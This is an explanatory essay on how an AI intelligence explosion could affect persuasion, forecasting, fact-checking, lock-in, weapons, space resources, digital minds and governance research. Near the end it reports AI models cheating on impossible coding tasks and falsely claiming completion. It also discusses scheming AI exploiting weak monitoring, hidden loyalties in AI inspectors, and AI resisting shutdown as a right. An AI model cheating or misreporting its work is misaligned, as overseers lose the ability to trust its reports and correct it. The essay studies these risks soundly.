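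In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more. Neither effect was detectable four and a half months later. Among people surveyed again five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

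This decay is less reassuring in an intelligence explosion. At ten times the normal pace, ten months would contain more than eight years of progress, so a temporary shift in opinion could last long enough to decide a vote on a hard-to-undo arrangement. But the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers. Few voters give a campaign 14 minutes of attention, and an AI may not be more persuasive than someone's friends or doctor.

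AI can also use facts to correct false beliefs. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which people discussed conspiracy theories with GPT-4. A short conversation reduced their belief by about a fifth, and the effect lasted about two months. Follow-up work suggested that the AI persuaded people mainly by citing relevant facts. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Costello and others, which found that language models can also effectively persuade people to believe conspiracies. They also mention earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. This is weak evidence against the worry that people will soon distrust everything AI tells them, and a reason not to rely on labels for protection.

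### Forecasting and its track record

In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that expert forecasters still outperformed the best language models. Eleven months later, Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), on tools for strategic awareness, described AI forecasters as comparable to strong human ones. Forethought imagines a tool that anyone could use like a search engine. If someone asked how good British AI will be in two years, the tool would turn this into several precise questions, look up how often similar things have happened, search for recent information, and return probabilities and an explanation of what the precise questions leave out.

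Users would need a track record before they could trust the answers. If a system often gives events a 70% chance, telling whether those events happen 70% of the time or only 60% takes roughly 80 independent forecasts with known outcomes. A company can collect these quickly for quarterly earnings, but nobody can score a forecast about 2035 until then. Researchers can avoid some of the wait by training a model only on text from before a certain date and asking it to predict what happened next.

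Forethought concedes that current AI systems are inconsistently calibrated and often fail to recognise unfamiliar situations. An intelligence explosion would raise many important questions that have few useful precedents, so a system's track record from slower years might be a poor guide to how well it would answer them. Forethought also proposes a tool that would simulate hundreds of possible futures for a decision, but it would be harder to check, because a simulated account of 2030 can be coherent and still wrong.

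### How a public fact-checking tool might work

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes "community notes for everything", which would extend X's Community Notes to the whole web. On X, users can write notes that add context to a post, and X displays a note if a large share of readers across the political spectrum find it helpful. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this works better than earlier fact-checking, partly because readers see the context next to the claim.

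The tool would read whatever page someone has open in a browser. An AI system would decide whether any claim on the page needed context, write a short note and link it to a longer report with sources. A second system would predict whether readers with different views would find the note helpful. If it predicted that they would, the note would appear at once, before a false claim could spread, and readers' actual ratings would then check the prediction.

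Forethought estimates very roughly that writing notes on a short post would cost between one and ten cents, or at most a thousandth of a cent per reader if 10,000 people read it. For an hour of one person's reading, having an AI check every sentence for misleading rhetoric could take 3 million tokens and cost anywhere from a dollar to hundreds of dollars. Because shared notes are so much cheaper, a single provider might end up writing them for everyone, which would give people a reason to try to control that provider.

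The tool would earn trust mainly through approval from opposing groups. Notes that only one side liked would not appear, so readers would have some reason to believe that the notes they saw were not propaganda. The same rule could leave the most divisive claims without any notes. Approval also differs from accuracy. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A system trained to win approval could therefore learn to write notes that please both sides but are wrong.

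Whoever owned the tool could train the predicting system to favour notes that suited them, or to ignore false claims by a particular politician. Readers would struggle to notice the second abuse because they would see only the notes that appeared. Outsiders could try to influence the ratings with fake accounts. An auditor could look for bias by changing only the party named in a post and checking whether the system still wrote a note. Forethought proposes such "flip tests" for AI models in general, but an auditor would need enough access to run many of them. The issue is already practical because major platforms are embracing user-written notes as an alternative to top-down fact-checking, according to *Beyond Community Notes* (2025). If professional fact-checkers lose their role, fewer people will be able to notice a manipulated system.

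### Negotiation and mediation

People who have accurate information may still have conflicting interests. An AI mediator could help by interviewing each side privately and searching for terms that everyone would accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI delegates could exchange secrets, agree on a deal, and then forget everything except the deal. Two governments negotiating limits on AI might use such delegates to compare sensitive facts about their data centres without either government keeping the other's information.

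But each side can gain by lying to the mediator. Suppose a seller would accept £40, a buyer would pay £60, and the mediator splits the difference between the limits they report. If both are honest, the price is £50. If only the buyer lies and claims a limit of £45, the price falls to £42.50. If the seller also lies and demands at least £55, the mediator finds no deal, although both would have gained from one. Giving the mediator access to private records would make lying harder, but both sides would have to trust it with them. *MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026), which explores how AI agents could assist human mediators, also warns that parties may act in bad faith.

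### Whether to build these tools early

Misleading claims and poor forecasts do harm at any speed of AI progress, so most of these tools would be useful even without an intelligence explosion. A fast takeoff mainly makes them more urgent. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought want to speed up the tools' development and use by collecting suitable data, lowering barriers to adoption and securing computing power. They accept that general AI progress limits how early a tool can arrive, but argue that having one even slightly earlier could be decisive.

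The Future of Life Foundation has tried to bring more people into this work through its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, which offered $25,000 to $50,000 for 12 weeks on pilot projects. Oly Sourbut, a researcher at the foundation, discussed the tools on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, including the risk that using them weakens people's own skills.

Slow adoption is probably the best reason to start work on these tools early. Forethought expects governments and companies to be the main users of forecasting tools at first. Someone inside each organisation would have to risk their reputation and part of a budget on a tool that may attract little demand until it is very good. Building a track record and persuading an agency to change its procedures also take time, and a better model would not necessarily speed up either.

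Companies may build much of the software anyway. AI-written notes appeared on X in 2025. *Facilitation in the AI Era* (Beacock and Saltz, 2025) sets out a roadmap for technology to support facilitators, which Jigsaw, a Google unit, developed with 22 of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that users in a competitive market will prefer honest and reliable models. Forethought is less confident, because AI companies might design products to hold users' attention or subtly change their opinions. The market argument seems strongest where customers can check a model's answers. A programmer soon finds out whether code runs, but participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could barely tell true political claims from false ones.

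A public record of which forecasters are reliable helps everyone but has no obvious buyer, while a trading firm will pay for accurate forecasts and keep them to itself. A reader of Forethought's *Strategic awareness tools* raises the related problem that most users will be passive, so someone has to reward the few who do the checking. Funders who want to support what companies would not provide might therefore do better to pay for audits and public track records than for another assistant.

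The same tools could help people who want to deceive others or seize power. Forethought acknowledges that better foresight could help someone scheme at the public's expense, and that if predictions improve with more computing power, the richest users will gain the most. It thinks the tools are most likely to do good if many people have them. It also thinks developing them is beneficial overall, but says people should revisit that judgement.

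Decision-makers may also ignore the tools' output. Officials can already consult impartial experts, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials choose advisers largely for loyalty, personal acquaintance and shared ideology. Other people often keep a political view after learning that a claim behind it is false. Some dangerous choices are also made knowingly, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, where teams understand the risk of disaster and still neglect safety. A good fact-checking tool would help an inspector who has a day to read a company's safety report, but not a president who has already decided to ignore it. Legislators could still use the tool to show that the president was wrong.

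## Weapons, space resources and digital minds: decisions that are hard to reverse

Some decisions about weapons, space and possibly conscious software may be impossible to reverse, whereas legislators can usually repeal a law based on bad advice once they notice the mistake. Nobody can call back probes that left the Solar System ten years ago, and a government that has given the vote to a billion AI systems would need their support to take it away. All three subjects are on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of grand challenges. A mistake in any of them matters more the longer its effects last.

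### Persistence and lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines lock-in by how predictable the future becomes. Before lock-in, it is notably uncertain how some important feature of the world will turn out in the long run. Afterwards, only a much smaller set of outcomes has a real chance. Human extinction is one example of lock-in. By this definition, an arrangement can last a long time without being locked in. The Outer Space Treaty has applied since 1967, but any member can leave with a year's notice, and nobody in 1967 could have been confident that it would survive this long.

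Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) instead describes lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilization's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues find this hard to apply because it depends on who is supposed to be able to make the change. If an AI police force could overturn a constitution but was designed never to want to, change is possible in one sense but predictably won't happen. They admit that their own definition also has a drawback, since it treats a dictator's rash decree the same as the settled view of a society that has debated its values for centuries and could still change its mind.

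Under the 2022 definition, lock-in also doesn't require a single ruler. It would count as lock-in if many independent groups left Earth in different directions and could never coordinate again. *What is lock-in?*, an essay that collects definitions, reports an earlier, narrower one by Jess Riedel that involves a singleton with stable values.

Lock-in on the scale these researchers have in mind would require a regime far more durable than any human institution so far. A regime with a 1% chance of collapse each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century, but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a millennium. For even odds of lasting a million years, its annual risk of collapse would have to be below one in a million.

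### How AI could keep an institution stable

Finnveden and colleagues think AI could make it possible for institutions to pursue the same values for a very long time. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person, which would let people record their values without loss and build institutions that faithfully act on them. With enough power, these institutions could also protect themselves from outsiders for at least millions of years.

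Recording values seems the easiest part. A written constitution leaves gaps, and judges centuries later must guess what its founders would have wanted. An AI designed to share the founders' values could give an opinion on cases they never imagined. Error correction would keep the AI's stored copy from decaying, and backups in many places would protect it from local disasters.

It is harder to make sure that AI officials keep acting on those values, because they must learn about a changing world, and learning might change their goals. The institution could regularly reset them to a well-tested state. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies, brief them in different ways and take a majority vote. If each copy errs 10% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 11 copies errs only about 0.03% of the time. But copies with the same training may all misjudge the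 same unfamiliar situation, and a vote would not reveal the mistake. A very cautious institution could avoid unfamiliar situations altogether, in the extreme case by halting philosophical inquiry or technological progress.

Finnveden and colleagues assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers support the institution, which would protect it from outsiders. It could then maintain loyal AI systems that far outnumber its opponents, and enough surveillance to stop anyone from building a rival power or settling beyond its reach. Much of the conclusion depends on this assumption, because countries that still compete with one another have to keep adapting, whatever their founders wanted.

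The failure of past regimes is weaker evidence against the argument than it looks. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because foreign armies destroyed it. Other regimes changed when their leaders died, or when inventions such as the printing press helped new ideas spread. A world government would have no foreign enemies, AI officials need not die, and inventions would stop disrupting society once nothing major was left to invent. A ruler would gain much more from loyal AI officials than from a longer life, because ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer, according to an analysis by Anders Sandberg that Finnveden and colleagues mention.

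Finnveden and colleagues consider their claims about recording and protecting values solid, but are less sure about preventing drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but cannot rule out every way an AI's values might change. They are most confident that stability could last a million years on Earth, since a society could achieve that by stagnating. They think even a trillion years of stability is more likely than not to be feasible, leaving aside the chance of meeting aliens.

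All of this concerns what people could do, and the paper discusses only briefly whether they would. One argument is that any society with some chance of entering a stable state will eventually do so. If the chance is 0.1% a year, the society has a 63% chance of entering one within a thousand years. But nobody knows the annual chance, and it could fall as people learn to avoid lock-in. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this may be the most important century in history, named lock-in as a weak point of his case in a 2021 Cold Takes post, *Weak point in "most important century"*. He called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report backed it. *AGI and Lock-in*, which grew partly out of Riedel's notes, supplies much of the missing technical argument, but how likely lock-in is remains an open question.

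The argument requires only roughly human-level AI, not an intelligence explosion, and stable institutions might come long after AI reaches that level. But rapid change would give people a reason to build them. If wars and shifts of power that now take generations happened within a few years, leaders might try to create stability just to survive. Once they had set up central enforcement and constant vetting of AI systems, making the arrangement last much longer might take few extra resources.

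### Weapons that outpace defences

A weapon can have irreversible effects much sooner than an institution can, and faster research may help attackers more than defenders. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both. But a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, transport it and give it to each recipient, and AI does much less to speed up those steps.

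Suppose a new threat appears every five years, and a defence against it takes one year to design and two years to produce and distribute. The population is protected for two years out of every five. If AI makes all design ten times faster but doesn't speed up production or distribution, a new threat appears every six months. Each defence still takes more than two years to reach everyone, and four more threats have appeared by then. The imbalance comes entirely from slow production and distribution, so preparation would help most there. Governments could build spare manufacturing capacity, plan distribution, and store equipment that works against many pathogens. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention stockpiles of protective suits, which would be useful even if nobody knew which disease to expect.

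The order in which capabilities arrive also matters. Chan and colleagues warn that models with dangerous biological knowledge might appear before developers have adequate safeguards against misuse. They are more hopeful about cybersecurity, where attack and defence are both largely digital and could speed up together. Even there, defence depends on organisations such as hospitals and power companies installing the fixes.

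Drones, by contrast, don't reproduce, so attackers need factories as well as defenders, and slow manufacturing restrains both. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry instead that a swarm is currently much cheaper to build and operate than to defend against. A defender would therefore have to outspend the attacker to keep up. They also estimate that an enormous force of insect-sized drones could fit inside one large aircraft hangar, which would make it hard for inspectors to find. Factories and component suppliers would be easier to monitor than finished drones, at least until automated production is common. AI might also help design cheaper ways to intercept drones, which would favour the defender.

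Better missile defences can be dangerous because nuclear deterrence depends on a country being able to retaliate after a surprise attack. Suppose a country has 200 warheads, a first strike would destroy half of them, and the attacker's missile defences would stop a tenth of the rest. Ninety would reach their targets. If better sensors let the attacker destroy 95% of the warheads and better defences stopped 80% of the remainder, only two would get through. Better sensors alone would leave nine, and better defences alone would leave 20. A government might tolerate each advance by a rival separately, then discover that together they have removed its deterrent.

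The weaker country might act before that point, perhaps because of exaggerated reports of its rival's progress. Chan and colleagues warn about such pre-emptive action but add that progress in fields where defence has the advantage could make the world more stable. Whether it does depends on what the advance protects. Defending cities against missiles can make a first strike safer for the attacker, whereas a first strike is pointless if the other side's submarines are protected from detection. Scanning the oceans or building a large defensive network would also take years of manufacturing, which would give the other side time to respond.

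One possible response is to build more warheads. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if robots enlarged the world's industrial base by several orders of magnitude, nuclear arsenals could grow in proportion. They think even a full exchange with today's arsenals would be unlikely to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, though this is disputed. They think one with far larger arsenals would be much more likely to do so. It would therefore be useful to limit warhead numbers before such an expansion, even if nobody can foresee which new weapons AI will produce.

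Diplomats would struggle to agree on new rules in time. In May 2026 the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 members, became the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome document, according to Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam’s presidency concludes* (2026). The next review cycle ends in 2031. If technology advanced ten times faster than it does today, the world would go through about fifty years of progress at today's pace between the two conferences. Governments have not abandoned the treaty, which remains in force, but the failure shows that they find it hard to update their rules.

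### Who gets the resources of space

A country that takes previously unowned resources may keep them, whereas a lead in weapons may disappear once other countries copy the weapons. People today use energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar collectors in space could supply over a billion times today's energy use by capturing a thousandth of the Sun's output at 10% efficiency. Energy use would have to double about 30 times to grow that much.

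They think automated industry could double every few years or even months. In a simple example, if each factory can build a copy of itself in two years and three-quarters of factories are used to build more, the number of factories doubles about every two and a half years. The table shows a hypothetical case in which two otherwise equal rivals expand at the same rate, one starts two years earlier, and each keeps whatever it reaches first.

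| Time for industry to double | Time to grow a billionfold | Leader's share when nothing is left to claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 75 years | 64% |
| 1 year | 30 years | 80% |
| 6 months | 15 years | 94% |

The rival has the same technology as the leader, but two years later. The leader's larger share becomes permanent because no resources are left to claim. This result depends on a first-come, first-served rule. If the two countries had agreed to divide the resources equally, the head start would not have affected their shares. Faster growth makes such an agreement more valuable to the country that expects to be second, and gives the leader more reason to refuse it.

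The Outer Space Treaty forbids countries to claim territory in space, whether by declaring sovereignty or by occupying it, and makes them responsible for what their companies do there. It leaves unclear who owns extracted material. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own what they mine in space, and Luxembourg followed in 2017. The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls for an international system to manage lunar resources, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. Energy could be harder to regulate than minerals, because a company that surrounds the Sun with collectors could leave little sunlight for anyone else without claiming territory.

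The United Nations may take up some of these questions at its fourth UNISPACE conference. In its *UNISPACE IV Non Paper*, the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA) argued for holding the conference in 2027 because work on space resources, lunar activities and sustainability would come together that year. The paper also cited the need for space services in developing countries. UNOOSA's *UNISPACE IV negotiating document* gave draft dates of 12 to 23 July 2027, still in brackets.

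In June 2026 the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which has 110 member states and decides by consensus, failed to agree on holding the proposed 2027 conference. Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, reports that many states supported the plan and that Austria offered money, though not enough to cover the shortfall. The committee also failed to adopt its annual report, so it had no agreed agenda for 2027. The chair proposed that members decide between sessions by a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless someone objects before a deadline, and that the General Assembly then take up the outcome (automatic transcript of United Nations, *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session, 858th meeting*, 2026). The conference is therefore possible but unconfirmed.

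Even if the conference takes place, it may achieve little on ownership. The committee's expert group on tracking objects in orbit has a mandate from 2025 to 2028. It is drafting recommendations on contact points for satellite operators and on sharing orbital data to prevent collisions, according to WAM's *UAE reaffirms commitment to international cooperation, space sustainability at UN* (2026). In June the group's members could not agree on the drafts, even though all spacefaring countries want to avoid collisions. Ownership would probably be harder to agree on, because any division of resources would leave some of these countries with less than they could take.

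The question of space resources may reasonably seem premature, because there is plenty of room to expand on Earth first. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that solar power from less than 2% of the oceans or deserts could increase energy use a hundredfold. At one doubling every two and a half years, industry would need almost 17 years to grow that much. Until then, few companies would have an economic reason to move heavy industry into space, where launches, repairs and long journeys add to the cost. The Emirati asteroid mission is planned to launch in 2028 and travel about five billion kilometres to explore seven asteroids, but not to mine them.

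An early start is even less decisive for reaching other stars. A probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light would take about 420 years to reach the nearest one. A probe launched fifty years later at ten times the speed would arrive more than three centuries earlier. Leaving first gives a lasting advantage only once propulsion has stopped improving much. Researchers can therefore wait to work out how to divide distant stars, but a rule about large-scale industry near the Sun could matter within decades if robots multiply as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse think possible.

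### Minds that people can copy

Rules about digital minds could become urgent sooner than rules about space, because copying software is much faster than building factories. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) defines a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. Nobody has a reliable test for this capacity, and many researchers doubt that current AI systems have it.

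Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. Eighteen worked on digital minds and 18 on AI research or policy. There were also 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, seven professional forecasters, and four people with no specific expertise. They considered only minds with roughly a human's capacity for wellbeing and suffering, or more. Their median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that someone will eventually create them. The median chance that this will have happened by a given year rose over time:

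| By the year | Median probability |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

Caviola and Saad warn that people who consider digital minds likely or important were probably overrepresented. The dates may be less biased than this suggests, since a larger and more representative survey of AI researchers, which they cite, also gave 2050 as the median year for a 50% chance, as did a sample of the American public. But this agreement is weak evidence because none of these groups can check whether a system has experiences.

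Participants expected the number of digital minds to grow fast. If the first digital mind is a machine-learning system that arrives by 2040, the median estimate was that digital minds would match the total welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. Present trends would produce roughly this growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that cheaper operation and additional chips could increase the number of AI systems about 25-fold a year. At that rate, a hundred conscious copies would become nearly a billion in five years. The comparison assumes that every copy counts as a separate mind with human-level welfare, which philosophers dispute. Still, the affected population could grow a millionfold in the time a government normally takes to write one law.

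Such numbers create a problem for voting. Imagine a country with 100 million human voters that grants equal votes to 100,000 digital minds. If their number grows 25-fold a year, they outnumber the humans after a little over two years. A company or politician could also make thousands of copies of a loyal supporter shortly before an election. The principle of one person, one vote works partly because nobody can manufacture adults. Several alternatives are possible, each with a serious drawback:

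- All copies of one original could share a single vote. But copies that lead separate lives for years may come to disagree about everything.
- Digital minds could elect a fixed share of the legislature. This protects human voters, but someone must choose the share, and it would soon bear no relation to the population.
- A limit on copying would preserve equal votes, at the price of close control over computing power and over how digital minds reproduce.
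- Legal protection without a vote would avoid the problem and leave digital minds dependent on other people's goodwill.

These difficulties apply much less to basic protection from harm, because protecting a billion copies does not deprive anyone else of a vote. The survey participants expected moderate public support for such protection within ten years of the first digital mind, but only limited support for full civil rights. They also expected the public to greatly underestimate how much digital minds could benefit or suffer.

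People could also make the opposite mistake and give consideration to AI systems that have no experiences. Most participants thought that only a minority of such systems would systematically claim to have experiences. But if there were a billion of them and 1% made the claim, ten million systems would be making it falsely, and giving them consideration could come at the expense of people. A system's claims won't settle whether it is conscious, because developers can train it to assert or deny that it is. Researchers would have to look for other evidence, such as how the system works internally.

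Some freedoms for AI would also conflict with human control. Caviola and Saad's participants disagreed about whether work on AI safety and work on digital welfare would help or hinder each other. Both can use methods that reveal what happens inside a model, and well-aligned systems would need less coercion. But developers also rely on monitoring AI systems and shutting them down. These measures may harm a system that has interests, yet a right to refuse them could leave people unable to stop a dangerous system. The conflict is sharper in Finnveden and colleagues' stable institution, which repeatedly resets its AI officials, reads their thoughts and starts up temporary copies to make decisions. The institution is meant to preserve humane values, but it could mistreat its own workers on an enormous scale.

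As a partial compromise, developers could keep the power to shut down any AI but store its data instead of deleting it, so that later generations could restart it if they concluded that it deserved to live. Storage would cost little compared with training. It wouldn't undo past suffering, however, and it would be harder to justify for billions of copies with different memories.

### Early rules and postponement

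Storing a model's data is one way to postpone an irreversible act. Governments could similarly delay large claims in space and agree not to deploy military systems that threaten a rival's ability to retaliate. The alternative is to settle the rules now, while that is still possible, but early rules may cause the lock-in that people want to avoid.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how this can happen. It recognises as nuclear powers only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. India first tested one in 1974 and has never joined, since it would have to do so as a state without nuclear weapons. The treaty was originally to last 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. It has probably helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but it has also preserved a distinction based on who had tested one by a particular date. A space treaty that divided resources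 according to present launch capacity, or a law that defined personhood by today's theories of consciousness, could preserve such distinctions for much longer.

An expiry date wouldn't reliably stop a rule from becoming permanent, because those who benefit from the rule can campaign to extend it. The date could also come far too late in an intelligence explosion. Lawmakers could instead require a review after a specific event, such as the construction of the first self-replicating factory in space or the first time most specialists accept a scientific test for consciousness. They would then have to agree on whether the event had occurred.

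Postponement also has drawbacks. When Caviola and Saad asked whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad, views were mixed but leaned slightly towards good. Supporters thought it would give people time to prepare and might also make AI safer. Opponents feared that it would delay the integration of safety measures and that the first digital minds would then appear when more was at stake. It could also be hard to tell which systems a moratorium covers, since a developer might create a conscious system without knowing it. Rocket launches are easy to observe, so postponement seems better suited to claims in space than to digital minds. Basic precautions against cruelty to digital minds could begin despite the uncertainty.

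Any postponement also needs enforcement. Preventing every country and company from sending probes beyond the Solar System for a century would take surveillance and the power to stop launches. Whoever held that power could decide never to lift the ban or use the power to take control on Earth. A short delay that each side can monitor with its own telescopes carries less of this risk than a permanent authority, but protects less against a determined cheat.

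Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the best kind of stable institution might resist all changes except those from approved sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Such an institution could still correct mistakes, but its founders would have to decide who may vote. If they excluded all AI systems, they might permanently deny a vote to most of the beings affected. If they included every system that claimed to be conscious, whoever owned the most computers could outvote everyone else. They could begin by protecting AI systems from harm and reconsider giving them the vote when the science of consciousness improves, but humans alone would then decide when it had improved enough.

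## Using AI labour for governance and strategy research

Few people research how to design a halt, how to prevent coups or what people owe to digital minds. An intelligence explosion would leave them less time but would also create a large research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and a thousandth of that labour would be 20,000 researchers. Several people in the field propose reserving some AI labour for governance questions and preparing the work in advance.

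### From a project list to automated strategy

Lukas Finnveden made an early version of this proposal in January 2024 in Forethought's *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well*, a set of project lists mainly for people who thought AI might transform the world within about ten years. In the list on governance, he warns that institutions barely keep up with technology now and would be in serious trouble if it advanced thirty times faster. In the list on improving people's beliefs, one of his favourite ideas was an organisation that would start using AI to investigate important questions. In *What's important in AI for epistemics* (August 2024), he added that AI companies and governments will probably have the best access to new models. He wanted to show them early what AI advice could do, so that they would invest in it.

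Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) examines which uses of AI people should speed up. Companies will build most of the valuable tools soon after they become possible, so nobody can bring one forward by decades. Extra effort might bring an obviously profitable tool forward by a few weeks, and one with few buyers, probably including tools for treaty verification, by many months or even years. A few months could matter if they change the order in which capabilities arrive, for example if screening for dangerous viruses improves before AI makes such viruses easy to design. Forethought suggests that about 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on such tools now, and perhaps more than half later, but doesn't show how it arrived at these figures.

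Low commercial demand isn't enough reason to speed up a tool's development. Forethought warns that coordination software could help a clique keep power, and that tools for making binding commitments could make extortion easier. A treaty monitor that only reports violations seems safer to develop early than a system that can commit a government to carrying out a threat.

Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* proposes using AI for macrostrategy, which is research on very broad questions such as which institutions digital minds would need. Forethought thinks that making AI capable of this work three to six months earlier could matter a great deal. It wants a plan to increase the output of this research a hundredfold, and funders prepared to spend far more than $100 million on running the models. MIRI's agenda also includes the question of what research people could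 prepare in advance for AI to do, although MIRI's researchers consider it reckless to rely on AI to solve alignment.

### Drafting and testing a verification agreement

Suppose the United States and China want to ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, and need a way to check compliance. AI could help at every stage, but each stage would need different data and human decisions.

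| Stage | What AI could do | What it would need | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the ban | Find loopholes, such as several linked runs that each stay below the limit | Records of how companies use data centres | Decide what to forbid and which secrets inspectors may never see |
| Draft the rules | Compare past treaties and write hundreds of versions | Treaty texts and, if governments release them, negotiating records | Choose the versions worth testing |
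| Attack the draft | Act as a cheating state that disguises a training run as ordinary use | Real chips on which to try the trick | Judge whether a government might cheat in some other way |
| Look for a deal | Search for terms both sides might accept | Each side's private limits | Bargain, sign and win approval at home |
| Monitor compliance | Read confidential logs and report only violations | A model that both governments trust | Decide how to respond to a violation |

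Attacking the draft is the easiest stage to automate because each test has a clear result, which is whether inspectors find the hidden run. If they miss 5% of hidden runs, they have only about a 5% chance of finding 59 in a row. A team that hides 59 runs and sees inspectors find them all can be fairly confident that the true miss rate is below 5%, but only for the methods of hiding runs that it tried. False alarms also matter. If the two countries carry out 1,000 permitted runs a year and the method wrongly flags 1% of them, it will produce ten false accusations a year. AI could help estimate that number, but the governments have to decide whether to accept it.

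The search for a deal has no comparable test. Forethought imagines AI exploring many possible agreements and predicting how different coalitions would view them. But a simulated Chinese government's acceptance of a draft is weak evidence that the real one would accept it. Forethought also suggests AI arms inspectors that both sides could trust not to leak secrets. Each government would first have to be confident that the other had not given the inspector a hidden loyalty, and current auditing methods can't guarantee this.

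### Why strategy is harder to automate than coding

Davidson pointed out that developers can check a program immediately but not a political plan. Someone who recommends a treaty may wait years to learn whether it was a good idea, and will never see what would have happened without it. According to Forethought, this shortage of known answers is one reason AI's strategic judgement lags behind its other skills. Training data contain few examples of excellent strategic thinking, and the people companies usually hire to rate models' answers may not recognise it.

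The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is most hopeful about automating research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, and would then use that research to help automate conceptual research safely. A commenter on the essay points out that companies can judge progress in AI capabilities by measures such as revenue, and can try again after a failure, while alignment depends on fallible human judgement. Much of governance has the same problem, so AI may become very good at improving AI well before it can give sound advice on how to govern the result.

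People also disagree about what a strategy should achieve. No experiment can show how much surveillance is acceptable in return for a lower risk of extinction. An AI trained on the preferences of one group of raters would tend to give that group's answer, and readers might mistake it for a finding. Asking the AI to show how its recommendation changes under different values would help, but someone would still have to choose which values to apply.

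AI labour may also produce arguments that are persuasive but wrong. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI is trying to deceive them. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice, and the remaining ones may be unlike those humans make. For example, an AI doing research might give a test file a name that reveals the test to the model being examined. Reports from copies of one model may also all repeat the same mistake.

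Current models sometimes claim to have completed tasks when they haven't. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of attempts. These false claims are easy to detect because the code doesn't work, but a false claim that a treaty is verifiable could go unnoticed until someone broke the treaty.

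The argument of Bowkis and colleagues applies somewhat less to treaties than to alignment, because the other parties to a treaty also look for flaws in it. Chinese negotiators would scrutinise an American draft, though they might not point out flaws that help China. Governments can also test an inspection method at a few sites before relying on it. Bowkis and colleagues set aside scheming, which would make matters worse. A misaligned AI would benefit directly from weak rules for monitoring AI, so trusting its work on verification without independent checks would be especially risky.

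### How AI agents do at open-ended research

The most relevant experiment so far comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model expects. For each question, Claude had six days, $3,000 of credit for running AI models, and rented chips for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results.

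The graders gave one of the AI agents' papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done nearly all the engineering without help, including repairing rented machines that kept crashing, but their judgement was much worse. One planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods but settled on the first after five hours. The other gave up on six approaches to detection within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the required kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this inference "a huge leap". A policy analyst who made the same mistake would tell a government that verification is impossible because the first six schemes had failed.

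An AI reviewer built into the setup rejected every draft and found many of the flaws that the experts later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both final papers were bad, so it is unclear whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one. Both agents left more than half of their credit unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, it used up its credit in just over two days and failed in most of the same ways.

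Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5, which may do better.

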